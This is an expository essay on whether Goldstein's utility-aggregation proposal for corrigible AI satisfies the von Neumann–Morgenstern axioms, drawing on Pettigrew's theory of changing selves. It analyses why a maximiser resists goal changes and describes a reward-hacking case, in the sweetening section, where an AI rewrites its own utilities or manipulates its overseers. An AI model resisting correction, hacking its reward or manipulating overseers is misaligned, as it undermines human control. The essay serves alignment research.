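# Aggregated utility and von Neumann–Morgenstern coherence

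## The theorem and the question it raises

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in the 1940s as part of their theory of games. It connects two ways of describing an agent, which is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. The first description gives the agent's preferences between options with uncertain results. The second assigns each possible result a number, called its utility, and says the agent picks the option with the highest utility on average. An agent fits the second description exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, the VNM axioms.

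But goals change when people acquire new tastes or engineers retrain AI systems. In 2019, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that an agent facing such a change should choose by a weighted average of its present and future utility functions. Simon Goldstein's *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* applied the proposal to AI systems in 2023. Goldstein holds that such an agent still satisfies the axioms. Whether he is right depends on what the theorem requires, which is less than people often suppose.

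### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in as much detail as the agent's preferences require. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery in which it has probability 1.

Suppose a traveller prefers a week by the sea to a week in the hills, and either of those to a week at home. The axioms constrain how the traveller ranks lotteries over these three outcomes.

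- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. The traveller can rank the hills against a coin toss between the sea and home, even if the result is a tie.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N prefers L to N, and the same goes for "at least as good as". The traveller prefers the sea to the hills and the hills to home, and so prefers the sea to home.
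- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture consisting mostly of L with a little N still beats M, and some mixture consisting mostly of N with a little L still loses to it. A 99% chance of the sea with a 1% chance of home beats the hills, and a 1% chance of the sea with a 99% chance of home does not.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. The traveller still prefers the sea trip to the hill trip when each carries the same 3% risk of cancellation.

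Some presentations count the axioms differently. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, for example, lists a fifth, Reduction, under which a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is worth the same as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. If a lottery is defined as just outcomes and their probabilities, Reduction follows from the definition. It is still a real assumption, because it requires the agent not to care how the chances arise unless the outcomes themselves record it.

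The numbers come out of the axioms like this. Give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. There is some gamble between the sea and home that the traveller finds exactly as good as the hills. Suppose it is the gamble with a 60% chance of the sea. Then the hills get a utility of 0.6. Now compare two lotteries:

- L: 50% sea, 50% home
- M: 80% hills, 20% home

By independence, the traveller can swap the hills inside M for the gamble that is just as good. M then turns into a 48% chance of the sea (0.8 × 0.6) and a 52% chance of home. L offers a 50% chance of the sea, so L wins. The same procedure boils down any lottery over the three outcomes to a chance of the best one against the worst, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility:

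EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the utility function. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is some function u such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M).

The harder direction of the "if and only if" is proving that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by a utility function, and the traveller's swap is the core of that proof. Goldstein's claim rests on the converse, which is easy to prove. If lotteries are ranked by expected utility, the ranking will be complete, transitive, continuous and independent, whatever numbers are assigned to the outcomes and whoever put them together.

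The utility function is also not quite unique, because multiplying every number by the same positive factor and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences unchanged. With a factor of 50 and a constant of 10, the traveller's utilities become 60, 40 and 10; L now scores 35 and M scores 34, so L still wins. No other kind of change preserves all the preferences. Squaring the original numbers, for example, gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the hills (0.36) worse than a coin toss between the sea and home (0.5). The traveller prefers the hills to that coin toss, 0.6 against 0.5. The numbers therefore represent relative distances, with the hills 60% of the way from home to the sea. The zero point and the unit are conventions, like those of a temperature scale.

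Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the choice of scale is harmless when there is only one function. It matters when someone averages two functions, because multiplying one of them by ten also multiplies its weight in the average by ten. The theorem provides no common unit for comparing them.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences than refusing them all. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with C, pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so it ends up with C again but three pence poorer. The argument has a flaw, which the textbook points out, because an agent that foresees the whole series will stop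 trading partway. A different sequence of offers fixes this by getting even a foresighted agent with these preferences to pay a penny for something it could have kept for free. According to the textbook, similar constructions exist for almost all violations of the axioms.

### What the theorem leaves open

The discussion so far leaves open what an outcome may include. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a case due to the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and would rather toss a fair coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", no utility function fits her preferences, because the expected utility of the toss lies halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes and so cannot exceed both. But her preference is hardly irrational, since she cares about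 fairness. The textbook advises checking whether the outcomes include everything that matters to the agent. Once "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him" are separate outcomes, a utility function can represent her preferences.

This repair is legitimate, but the more finely it divides outcomes, the less the axioms forbid. At the limit, an outcome is a whole history, the full sequence of states and actions, and the axioms allow an agent to care about anything that happens along the way. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, separates preferences over future states of the world from all other kinds of preference, a distinction that bears on the best-known coherence arguments about AI.

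The theorem also applies however the preferences arose, whether through evolution, a training run, or a programmer overwriting a file.

The agent also doesn't need to calculate anything. The traveller never multiplied 0.8 by 0.6; the theorem only guarantees that someone else could describe the choices that way. The same is true of an aggregating agent. When a reader of the draft summarised the proposal as a design in which humans can change the utility function the agent runs on, Goldstein agreed and added that an agent might behave this way without being designed to.

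The VNM theorem guarantees coherence at a moment but not dynamic consistency, which requires that what an agent now prefers to do later is what it will prefer when the time comes. All four axioms concern a single ranking of lotteries, the one the agent has at one moment. Suppose that on Monday the traveller prefers to spend Wednesday by the sea, and on Tuesday, with no new information, prefers to spend it in the hills. The traveller is dynamically inconsistent, but each day's preferences can satisfy all four axioms because no axiom links Monday's ranking to Tuesday's.

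### Two meanings of "fixed"

The phrase "fixed utility function" is ambiguous on this point. It can mean that the agent uses one function for all lotteries at a given moment, so that it does not rank the sea by one standard when the odds are good and by another when they are poor. It can also mean that the agent keeps the same function for its whole life.

The theorem gives an agent a utility function that is fixed only in the momentary sense. The traveller whose tastes change overnight has one function that covers all lotteries on Monday and another that covers them all on Tuesday. Conversely, an agent's preferences could stay the same for its whole life but violate independence, in which case it would never have a VNM utility function.

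Goldstein's draft uses the phrase to describe Pettigrew's theory, in which agents "don't simply maximize the expectation of a fixed utility function". Aggregation would conflict with the theorem if the phrase were meant in the momentary sense, but not if it were meant in the lifelong sense. The rest of the draft fits the lifelong sense much better, because the aggregating agent does maximise the expectation of a single function, an average, at each moment.

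### Where the claim comes from

Goldstein wrote the draft for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety while he was an associate professor at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy at Australian Catholic University. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, with a request for comments. *Corrigibility*, a topic page on the related forum LessWrong, lists its date as 12 May 2023.

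It addresses how to make an AI system corrigible, which for Goldstein means that the system lets humans change its goals. An ordinary maximiser has a reason to resist such a change because it evaluates the change by its present utility function. If it wants paperclips and its makers want it to want staples, the change will lead to fewer paperclips. Goldstein's remedy is for the agent to evaluate the change by its future function as well. The agent then chooses by aggregated utility, a weighted average of component utilities, each belonging to one self. A self is the agent at one time, with the utility function it has then.

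One commenter asked whether such an agent could equally be modelled as a non-corrigible utility maximiser with a more complicated utility function. Goldstein agreed that it could, and replied that the complicated function is the aggregate itself. He said the choice between "corrigible" and "non-corrigible" is partly verbal, since it depends on how utility is defined, but he considers it a substantive question whether the resulting AI is safer.

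The same commenter also asked about a link to geometric rationality, which prompted the claim about the axioms. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses the term for a cluster of techniques that tend to maximise the expected logarithm of some quantity instead of its average. After what he called a quick first pass, Goldstein answered that geometric rationality departs from the VNM axioms by using random sampling, whereas utility aggregation is consistent with them "because it just replaces the ordinary utility function with aggregated utility".

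The contrast holds, but the break with VNM comes from giving up the independence axiom, as Garrabrant does in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, and not exactly from random sampling. Without that axiom, his agent sometimes strictly prefers a lottery to each of its outcomes, which a VNM agent never does. The mother's coin toss involves the same preference, but the textbook handles it by redescribing the outcomes, while Garrabrant changes the axioms.

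Goldstein's own half of the contrast rests on a short argument. Any function on outcomes can serve as a utility function, so an average of such functions can too. This is right, provided the aggregate assigns one number to each outcome. But in the draft, the agent's future utility function depends on what the agent does now and how the world responds, so the same pile of paperclips and staples could get different numbers depending on which future self comes to exist. Unless the outcomes specify which self that is, no single function can replace the agent's original one.

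The replacement also happens anew at each moment. In the draft's worked example, the later agent gives no weight to its earlier function. Goldstein defends this in a footnote, arguing that if future AIs gave weight to their past utilities, there would always be a limit on how far humans could persuade an AI to modify its present ones. This makes sense for his purpose, but giving past functions no weight also means that today's aggregate includes today's function and tomorrow's leaves it out. The agent's standard of choice can therefore shift between the two days by design. The theorem allows this for the same reason it allows the traveller's change of heart.

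### Three things that go by the name of aggregation

"Aggregating utility over time" can mean at least three different operations, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others. The example of a two-day trip shows how they differ.

In Pettigrew's and Goldstein's operation, each self judges the whole trip. Monday's self gives it 8, Tuesday's self gives it 4, and with equal weights the aggregated utility is 6. Both selves judge the same two days, and their scores differ because their tastes differ.

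Adding utility step by step involves only one set of preferences. If an agent assigns 5 to Monday and 3 to Tuesday, the two-day history gets 8. Designers of reinforcement learning systems, which learn from numerical rewards, usually score behaviour this way, often discounting later rewards.

A recursive rule works backwards from the end, and it need not be a sum of expected scores. Suppose the value of the trip is Monday's score plus the worst possible score for Tuesday. Monday again scores 5, and a coin flip decides whether Tuesday scores 3 or 9. Adding expected scores gives 5 + 6 = 11. The recursive rule gives 5 + 3 = 8, and would still give 8 if the chance of the bad Tuesday were one in a million. An agent with this rule prefers a trip that is certain to score 10 to any gamble between 14 and 8, however favourable the odds, which violates continuity. Other recursive rules are less extreme,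 and each needs its own test.

Goldstein's sentence is about averaging across selves, so we first define that average, describing outcomes in enough detail for it to be a proper function. We then check the four axioms one by one at a single moment, and consider whether a weighted sum is the only way of combining selves that satisfies them. We treat step-by-step sums separately because they look like the average when written out. Next we turn to dynamic consistency, where the theorem doesn't help. Finally, we use these results to assess the argument that a coherent agent must maximise one utility function for life, and to judge whether an agent that aggregates would let people change its goals.

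## How to build an aggregated utility function

The aggregated utility function was first proposed to address how people should choose when their values may change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and becoming a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. Conservation work leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her well, while police work leaves very little and would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If Aneri joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity much more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now.

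Under expected utility theory, Aneri should choose by her utilities, but she has one set now and may have another later. If only the present set counts, she can rationally give up her present values only when doing so serves them. A paperclip maximiser refuses to become a staple maximiser for the same reason. If only the later set counts, her present values have no bearing on whether she should keep them.

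One way out is to deny that values change. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays wants a pleasant taste all week, and only the means to it vary. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream. For Aneri, though, this approach means scoring each moment of her life by how well it satisfies her preferences at that moment. The police job then scores highest, however far it takes her from what she values now. The approach also fails for a novelist who longs to have written a book while she is writing it, but stops caring once she has finished. Her desire is never satisfied while she has it, yet it is hardly irrational for her to write the book.

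Aneri might instead defer to her preferences about which preferences to have. This is good advice for a solemn man who wishes he were a bit more frivolous. But these higher-order preferences can change along with the ordinary ones, which raises the same question about them, and Pettigrew sees no reason why they should take priority when the two conflict.

Pettigrew also considers treating a change of values as a change of opinion about what is objectively valuable, so that Aneri could handle it like any other change of belief. This would work if there were a single correct utility function. That function would have to specify whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much, and Pettigrew finds it implausible that such a function exists.

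His own answer draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine a group's judgments. He treats a person as a group of selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of them all. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on Cardiff University's Open for Debate blog, he compares this to politics, where someone can rationally choose against their own narrow interests out of regard for other people.

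This picture works only if the selves have utilities that exist apart from what the whole agent chooses. Some decision theorists treat a utility function as just a summary of an agent's preferences. They can object that an agent who chooses by an average has that average as its utility function. Pettigrew grants that this would be correct on their view, but he thinks strengths of desire are real features of a mind, which show up in how disappointed someone is to miss out on a thing or how big a risk they will take to get it. He can therefore separate the "local" utilities that Aneri has at one time, which are the components, from the "global" utilities she should use to decide, which are the aggregate. The global utility function is also the one an observer would recover from the agent's choices by the VNM method. In an AI system, the local utilities could be numbers stored in a file.

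### What to combine

Each self's preferences between the available options come from the expected value it assigns to each option, which depends on its beliefs and utilities. One could combine the selves' preferences, their expected values, or their beliefs and utilities, and the result can depend on which of these one combines.

Combining only preference rankings loses too much information, because rankings omit how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Suppose three selves score option A at 10, 4 and 7, and option B at 1, 5 and 3. The average is 7 for A and 3 for B. Now suppose they score A at 5, 1 and 6, and B at 4, 10 and 4. Every self still ranks the two options the same way, but the averages are now 4 for A and 6 for B. A method that uses only rankings must give the same result in both cases.

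Another problem with rankings is that, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, no method of combining them can satisfy three conditions at once: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group; no single member's ranking always becomes the group's; and the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how the members rank A against B. Pettigrew is willing to drop the last condition, because where a self places other options relative to A and B gives some clue to how strongly it prefers one to the other, and that strength ought to matter. But the clue is a poor one, and it is unnecessary when the utilities themselves are available.

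Pettigrew argues that combining expected values, though it looks more promising, goes wrong when the members of a group agree for incompatible reasons. In his example, a couple, Isaak and Jeremy, are choosing between two restaurants without knowing which of two menus each restaurant is serving.

| | Silvio's, menu 1 | Silvio's, menu 2 | Thai Garden, menu 1 | Thai Garden, menu 2 | Confidence in menu 1 |
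|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Jeremy | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 90% |

Isaak's expected values are 2.1 for Silvio's and 1.9 for Thai Garden. Jeremy's are 3.7 and 2.9. Both prefer Silvio's, which also scores higher on any weighted average of their expected values. But if the couple average their beliefs and their utilities separately, with equal weights, each menu has a 50% chance. Silvio's then scores 2.5 and Thai Garden scores 4, so the couple choose Thai Garden even though both of them prefer Silvio's.

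This looks like a strong argument for averaging expected values instead. Pettigrew replies that their agreement is superficial. Isaak would love Thai Garden on menu 1 but doubts that menu 1 is on, while Jeremy is fairly sure that it is but doesn't love Thai Garden. Pettigrew compares them to two rescuers trying to save ten miners, who are all trapped in one of two flooding shafts. The rescuers can block only one shaft. One is certain the miners are in shaft A, the other is certain they are in shaft B, and each thinks that blocking the right shaft will save all ten. They agree that blocking one of the shafts is better than leaving both open, but disagree about which one. Leaving both open saves nine miners for certain, while blocking either shaft saves five on average if each rescuer's opinion counts equally, so the group should leave both open despite the agreement.

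His other argument bears more directly on the VNM axioms. Philippe Mongin proved that for many groups, no ranking that respects the members' unanimous preferences can come from a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Such a ranking violates standard axioms of rational preference. The conflict arises because members have different beliefs. If all the selves assign the same probabilities, and each self's weight is the same in every state of the world, averaging expected values gives the same result as averaging utilities. The probabilities in VNM lotteries are given, so there is little dispute between the two methods in that setting.

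Pettigrew averages the utilities of all the selves but uses only the agent's current beliefs. All the selves want accurate beliefs, so none of them has grounds for complaint if the present self has taken account of everything it knows about what the others believe and why. The present self doesn't have to adopt the beliefs it expects to have later. Someone who has just swallowed magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be convinced they are floating in outer space, but they should not start believing it now. Utilities have no shared aim like accuracy, so a future self could fairly complain if the present self considered only its own utilities.

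The method's verdict can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes, a problem Pettigrew traces to the work of Matthias Hild. Suppose Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. The film is either a biopic of the president, which Maura would rate at 3 and Noni at −5, or a political drama, which they would rate the other way round. Each is 75% confident that it is the one they would enjoy. "Seeing *Washington*" is therefore worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 to each of them, so the average is 1 and they should go. But if the outcomes specify which film it is, the average is −1 for both the biopic and the drama, so they should stay at home.

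Under the vaguer description, each person's utility for "seeing *Washington*" depends partly on their private beliefs. The same thing can happen to one person whose beliefs and values change together. In Pettigrew's example of a decision to adopt a child, adopting beats not adopting by 2 to 1 when the outcomes specify only whether the adoption happens, but loses by 0 to 1 when they also specify whether the child turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert.

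His remedy is to describe outcomes so finely that further detail would not change the utilities of any past, present or possible future self. This can require more detail than the present agent's preferences do. If a paperclip maximiser might one day care about staples, the descriptions must include staples from the beginning.

### Which selves, and how much each one counts

For Pettigrew, a state of the world specifies both how things are outside the agent and which utility function the agent has at each time. In one possible state, Aneri is a police officer and has come to love rules. In another, she is a conservation officer with the values she has today. The aggregate utility of a state is a weighted average of the utilities that the agent's selves assign to its external part, counting only the selves that exist in that state.

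Uncertainty about future selves therefore goes into the probabilities of the states, not into the weights. If Aneri thinks there is a 70% chance that police work would change her, the states in which it changes her have a total probability of 70%. The weights separately determine how much the changed self counts within those states.

Pettigrew's list also includes past selves. He gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician but now wants only to study physics. On the same day, she is invited to join a band and offered a university place, which raises the question of whether her past preferences should still count. In a later summary for Open for Debate, he suggests that a past self may deserve some weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Goldstein leaves past selves out, and he replaces the word "past" with an ellipsis when he quotes Pettigrew's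 rule.

No weight can be negative, and within each state the weights add up to 1. Without that second condition, a state could score higher just because it contained more selves. For Aneri, Pettigrew suggests utilities of 3 for police work and 5 for conservation work by her present values. If she joins the police, her later self will give police work 10 and conservation work 1. If she doesn't, her values stay as they are. Let α be the weight of her present self, and ignore her past selves. The two careers then score:

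Police: 3α + 10(1 − α)

Conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

Police work wins if α is less than 5/7, or about 71%. With equal weights it scores 6.5 and wins comfortably.

Burri (2022) points out in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that the part of the theory about rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so it doesn't settle whether α should be less than 5/7. Aneri could take either job and afterwards find weights that justify it. Pettigrew is aware of this and spends the second half of his book on which weights are reasonable, as opposed to rationally required. The designers of an AI system would set the weights themselves, so they wouldn't need to derive them from a theory of rationality, but they would need some other reason for their choice.

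### Goldstein's formulas

Goldstein takes over this structure with two times, a present numbered 0 and a future numbered 1. The aggregated utility of performing action A in state s is:

U_G(A, s) = Σᵢ α(s,i) · U(s,i)(A, s)

Here U(s,i) is the utility function that the agent has in state s at time i, and α(s,i) is its weight. The sum runs over the times. The value of the action itself is an ordinary expectation:

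V_G(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · U_G(A, s)

P(s | A) is the probability of state s given that the agent performs A, and the sum runs over the states. The formula differs from the standard one only in that it has U_G in place of the agent's present utility function.

In his example, an AI has already made 500 paperclips and assigns 1 util, or unit of utility, to each. It can keep its utility function and make 500 more, or let its makers switch it to one that assigns 10 utils to each staple and none to paperclips, in which case it will make 500 staples. Both selves have a weight of one half.

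| Action | Result | Present self | Future self | Aggregated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1000 paperclips | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Switch | 500 paperclips, 500 staples | 500 | 5000 | 2750 |

An ordinary maximiser refuses to switch because it considers only the present self's scores, which are 1000 for staying and 500 for switching. The aggregating AI switches because it compares 1000 with 2750.

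Goldstein then supposes that each action leads to the intended state only 90% of the time. He gives an aggregated utility of 250 to the case where the AI tries to keep its function and ends up with the staple one, and 500 to the case where it tries to switch and fails:

V_G(keep) = 0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 × 250 = 925

V_G(switch) = 0.9 × 2750 + 0.1 × 500 = 2525

Goldstein defines the staple state as one in which the AI goes on to make 500 staples, and the paperclip state as one in which it makes 500 more paperclips. By those definitions, the two mishaps should score 2750 and 1000, not 250 and 500. The lower scores would make sense if the AI made nothing more after a mishap and was left with its original 500 paperclips. Using the higher scores changes the totals to 1175 and 2575, but switching wins by a wide margin either way.

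### Why the selves need a common scale

The margin is wide because each staple is worth 10 utils. If a staple is worth x utils, switching scores (500 + 500x)/2, which exceeds 1000 only if x is greater than 3. The zero point of the staple function matters just as much. Subtracting 4000 from every value it assigns lowers the future self's score for the same 500 staples from 5000 to 1000.

| Staple function | Future self's score | Aggregated utility of switching | Verdict (keeping scores 1000) |
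|---|---|---|---|
| 10 utils per staple | 5000 | 2750 | Switch |
| 3 utils per staple | 1500 | 1000 | Tie |
| 1 util per staple | 500 | 500 | Keep |
| 10 utils per staple, minus 4000 | 1000 | 750 | Keep |

All four rows describe the same preferences, because they differ only in their unit and zero point. These are arbitrary for the staple maximiser itself, but together they determine whether the AI accepts the change.

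The unit matters because it acts as an extra weight. The zero matters because a staple-loving self exists only if the AI switches, so subtracting 4000 from that self's function lowers only the score of switching. If that self were going to exist whatever the AI did, the subtraction would lower the scores of both actions by 2000 and wouldn't affect the choice between them.

The same is true of Aneri. Her future police self gives conservation work a utility of 1, but the calculation never uses that number, because the police self never exists if she chooses conservation. Changing the 1 to a 9 would not affect the result. The result depends on how highly the police self rates police work, not on which job it prefers. If we subtract 4 from all the police self's utilities, its preferences stay the same, but police work now scores 4.5 at equal weights and loses to conservation.

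So the aggregate needs information that the preferences of the selves, taken one at a time, do not contain.

### Where a common scale might come from

Economists face the same problem when they compare the utilities of different people, and Pettigrew goes through their solutions. John Harsanyi's relies on empathy. If Aneri can judge whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and can do the same for gambles over such pairs, the VNM method will put Ben's and Camille's utilities on one scale. She might try this with her own selves. But empathy with a future self is least reliable for the changes that make the problem hard, such as becoming a parent.

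The zero-one rule assigns 0 to every self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who imagines worse and worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0, which raises his utility for everything between it and his best outcome, including lemon ice cream, even though imagining torture doesn't make anyone value ice cream more.

The paperclip case has the same weakness. Suppose the possible outcomes run from no paperclips to 1000, and from no staples to 500. If the AI keeps its utility function, that option scores 1, because its present and future selves both get their best outcome. Switching scores 0.5 for the present self and 1 for the future self, an average of 0.75, so the AI keeps its function. If we add an outcome with 10,000 paperclips, which the AI cannot produce, the score for keeping falls to 0.1 and the score for switching to 0.525, so the AI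 switches.

Another approach is to look for fixed points, meaning two outcomes that each have the same utility for both selves. Jacob Ross suggested this for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, since rival theories agree about many cases. Chocolate and vanilla ice cream don't give Aneri fixed points, even if she feels that joining the police hasn't changed how much she values them. A full description of an outcome includes her job, and she now values every outcome with police work in it more than she did. A vaguer outcome, such as "eating chocolate ice cream", also has a different utility for each self, because her earlier self averages over the jobs she might have, while her later self knows which one she has.

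Aneri can truthfully report that having chocolate instead of vanilla makes as much difference to her as it used to. Pettigrew calls this the fixed interval solution. It sets a common unit, because one difference in utility is the same size for both selves, but it does not set a common zero. A common unit would be enough if the same selves existed whatever she chose, but it is not enough for Aneri or for an AI deciding whether to become a staple maximiser.

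Pettigrew settles on a method he calls matching intervals. The agent compares the change in how much she values one outcome over time with the difference between two outcomes at a single time. Two such comparisons, for different outcomes, fix both the unit and the zero. Pettigrew needs only judgments that two differences are equal, but multiples make the idea easier to follow. Aneri's present utilities are 3 for police work and 5 for conservation work, a gap of 2. If she judges that police work has risen in her estimation by three and a half times that gap, its new utility is 10. If she judges that conservation work has fallen by twice the gap, its new utility is 1.

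He raises no objection to this solution, but it has a timing problem. Whoever makes the comparison must know both sets of values, and Pettigrew assigns it to the later self, who remembers the earlier one. Aneri has to choose before that self exists, so she must predict its judgment. As Burri notes, the philosophers L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss both doubt that people can adequately predict how a transformative experience would change what they value. Pettigrew answers them at length, but matching intervals is open to the same doubt.

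For an AI system the difficulty is different. If engineers overwrite its utility function, the system may not remember how much it used to care about paperclips, and there may be no fact about this for it to report. The relation between the old and new utility scales then depends only on the numbers the engineers chose.

### Sweetening

Goldstein uses that freedom. He argues that an aggregating AI will accept a new function if it trusts its makers to install the one they promised, and if the new function assigns higher utilities to results about as hard to produce as those the old one rewards. He calls the second condition the sweetening condition. In the paperclip case, the sweetener is the 10 utils per staple. He suggests starting AI systems with fairly "dull" functions to leave room for sweeter ones later.

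Changing the 1 to a 10 doesn't change the future staple maximiser's preferences or the 500 staples it makes, so its life is no better by its own standards. The larger number matters only because the earlier AI includes it in an average.

An AI can have a reason to raise its own utilities even when nobody offers to raise them. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can spend its remaining time rewriting its own function to assign 10 utils per paperclip, and makes no more paperclips as a result. Its present self scores the 500 it already has at 500, its future self scores them at 5000, and the average is 2750. If it kept working, it would have 1000 paperclips and score only 1000, so it prefers the rewrite even though it ends up with half as many paperclips. Goldstein recognises this problem, which he calls reward hacking, and adds that an AI unable to rewrite its own function would have a motive to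 manipulate the people who can.

Something similar can happen to people. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a government nudging someone who prefers to remain child-free into adopting a child. The new parent is glad of the nudge, but only because parenthood has changed their values. Pettigrew doesn't think their approval makes the nudge legitimate.

Pettigrew's remedy, in book passages that Goldstein quotes, is to give more weight to selves whose utility functions are close to the present one. Goldstein applies this to AI by giving less weight to functions with more extreme numbers. If the staple function at 10 utils has a weight of 0.1, switching scores 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 5000 = 950, and the AI keeps its paperclip function. The same weight stops it from rewriting its own function. Goldstein also derives weights that would make the AI exactly indifferent to a change.

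He also says that with suitable weights the AI will be more motivated to adopt a weak staple function, at roughly 1 util per staple, than a strong one at 10, but his own numbers contradict this. At exactly 1 util, both selves score the result of switching at 500, so the average is 500 whatever the weights. Switching to the strong function averages more than 500 if that function has any weight. The AI would therefore prefer the strong function to the weak one. It would also prefer to keep its present function, at 1000, than adopt the weak one, so in this example it has no reason to accept a correction without sweetening.

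Similarity also depends on the scale. A function that assigns 10 utils per paperclip represents the same preferences as one that assigns 1. A distance measure based only on preferences would treat them as identical, give the rewritten self full weight, and leave the temptation in place. To block it, the measure has to compare the numbers themselves, which requires someone to have already fixed a common scale.

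Burri raises an objection that applies even with a perfect scale. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can bind himself now to give part of his pension to charity, although he knows that once he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Weighting by similarity favours his present self, and so the charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same weights tell her to commit the money to portraits, even though her later values are arguably better. An AI system with badly mistaken goals is in Fernanda's position, because the further its makers need to move it from its present utility function, the less weight the corrected function will have.

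## Checking the axioms at a single moment

At a single moment, Goldstein's claim is correct as long as each outcome has exactly one aggregated utility. The proof is short. Suppose every outcome o contains certain selves, and each self i has a utility uᵢ(o) and a weight αᵢ(o) that depend on nothing except o. Then the aggregated utility of o is a single number:

U(o) = α₀(o)u₀(o) + α₁(o)u₁(o) + …

A lottery L gives each outcome o a probability L(o), and its value is the expectation of U:

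V(L) = Σₒ L(o) · U(o)

Now take a mixture that leads to L with probability λ and to a third lottery N otherwise. It gives each outcome the probability λL(o) + (1 − λ)N(o). Multiplying by U(o) and adding up gives:

V(mixture) = λV(L) + (1 − λ)V(N)

So the value of a mixture lies on a straight line between the values of its parts, and all four axioms follow.

- Completeness and transitivity: V gives every lottery a number. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, and "at least as large as" is transitive.
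- Independence: mix L and M with the same N in the same proportion. The term (1 − λ)V(N) appears in both totals and cancels, so they differ by λ(V(L) − V(M)). For any λ above 0, this has the same sign as V(L) − V(M).
- Continuity: if V(L) > V(M) > V(N), then moving λ from 0 to 1 takes the mixture of L and N from V(N) to V(L) without a jump. It passes V(M) at one point. Every larger λ beats M and every smaller one loses to it.

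In the paperclip case with equal weights, switching to staples has an aggregated utility of 2750 and keeping the paperclip function has 1000. Suppose either plan carries a 20% risk that the factory closes, leaving the AI with its first 500 paperclips and its old function, an outcome worth 500. Switching then scores 0.8 × 2750 + 0.2 × 500 = 2300 and keeping scores 900. The gap shrinks from 1750 to 1400, which is 80% of its former size, and switching would still score higher under any shared risk below 100%. For continuity, suppose the AI could gamble on switching, with closure if it lost. It would be indifferent between the gamble and keeping its function at a 2/9 chance of success (about 22%), and would prefer the gamble at any higher chance.

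This is the textbook argument. Peterson gives it as the last of three parts in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive continuity from linearity in the same way. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formalises the theorem for a computer to check, including the claim that the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient.

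The proof allows weights to vary from outcome to outcome, so Pettigrew's rule of giving less weight to selves with unfamiliar values satisfies the axioms, provided the weight depends only on which selves the outcome contains. Goldstein's formulas rank actions, whereas the axioms concern lotteries, but each action A determines a lottery that gives every state s the probability P(s | A). He points out that a causal version of the theory would replace this conditional probability with a measure of what the action brings about. The proof also covers that version, because each action still determines one set of probabilities.

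### What an outcome has to include

The requirement that each outcome has one aggregated utility is easy to break. An AI might end up with 500 paperclips and 500 staples because it accepted the staple function and made the staples itself, and the result is then worth 2750. The same result is worth only 500 if the AI still cares only about paperclips, which might happen if its machinery broke down after the first 500 paperclips and a neighbouring factory made the staples.

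If outcomes consist only of physical results, these two histories are the same outcome, yet the AI prefers one to the other. No ranking can place an outcome above itself, so the AI has no ranking of physical results to which the axioms could apply. Averaging the two numbers doesn't help, because the average changes with the probability that the AI holds the staple function, and the VNM utility of an outcome can't change with probabilities. If that probability is 40%, the average is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 2750 = 1400, and at 80% it is 2300.

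The remedy is to include the agent's utility functions in the outcome, as Pettigrew does in his states. But each component utility applies only to acts and to the world outside the agent. The paperclip self, for example, counts paperclips and doesn't care what it will later want. The aggregate distinguishes between futures in which the agent wants different things, even when none of its components does.

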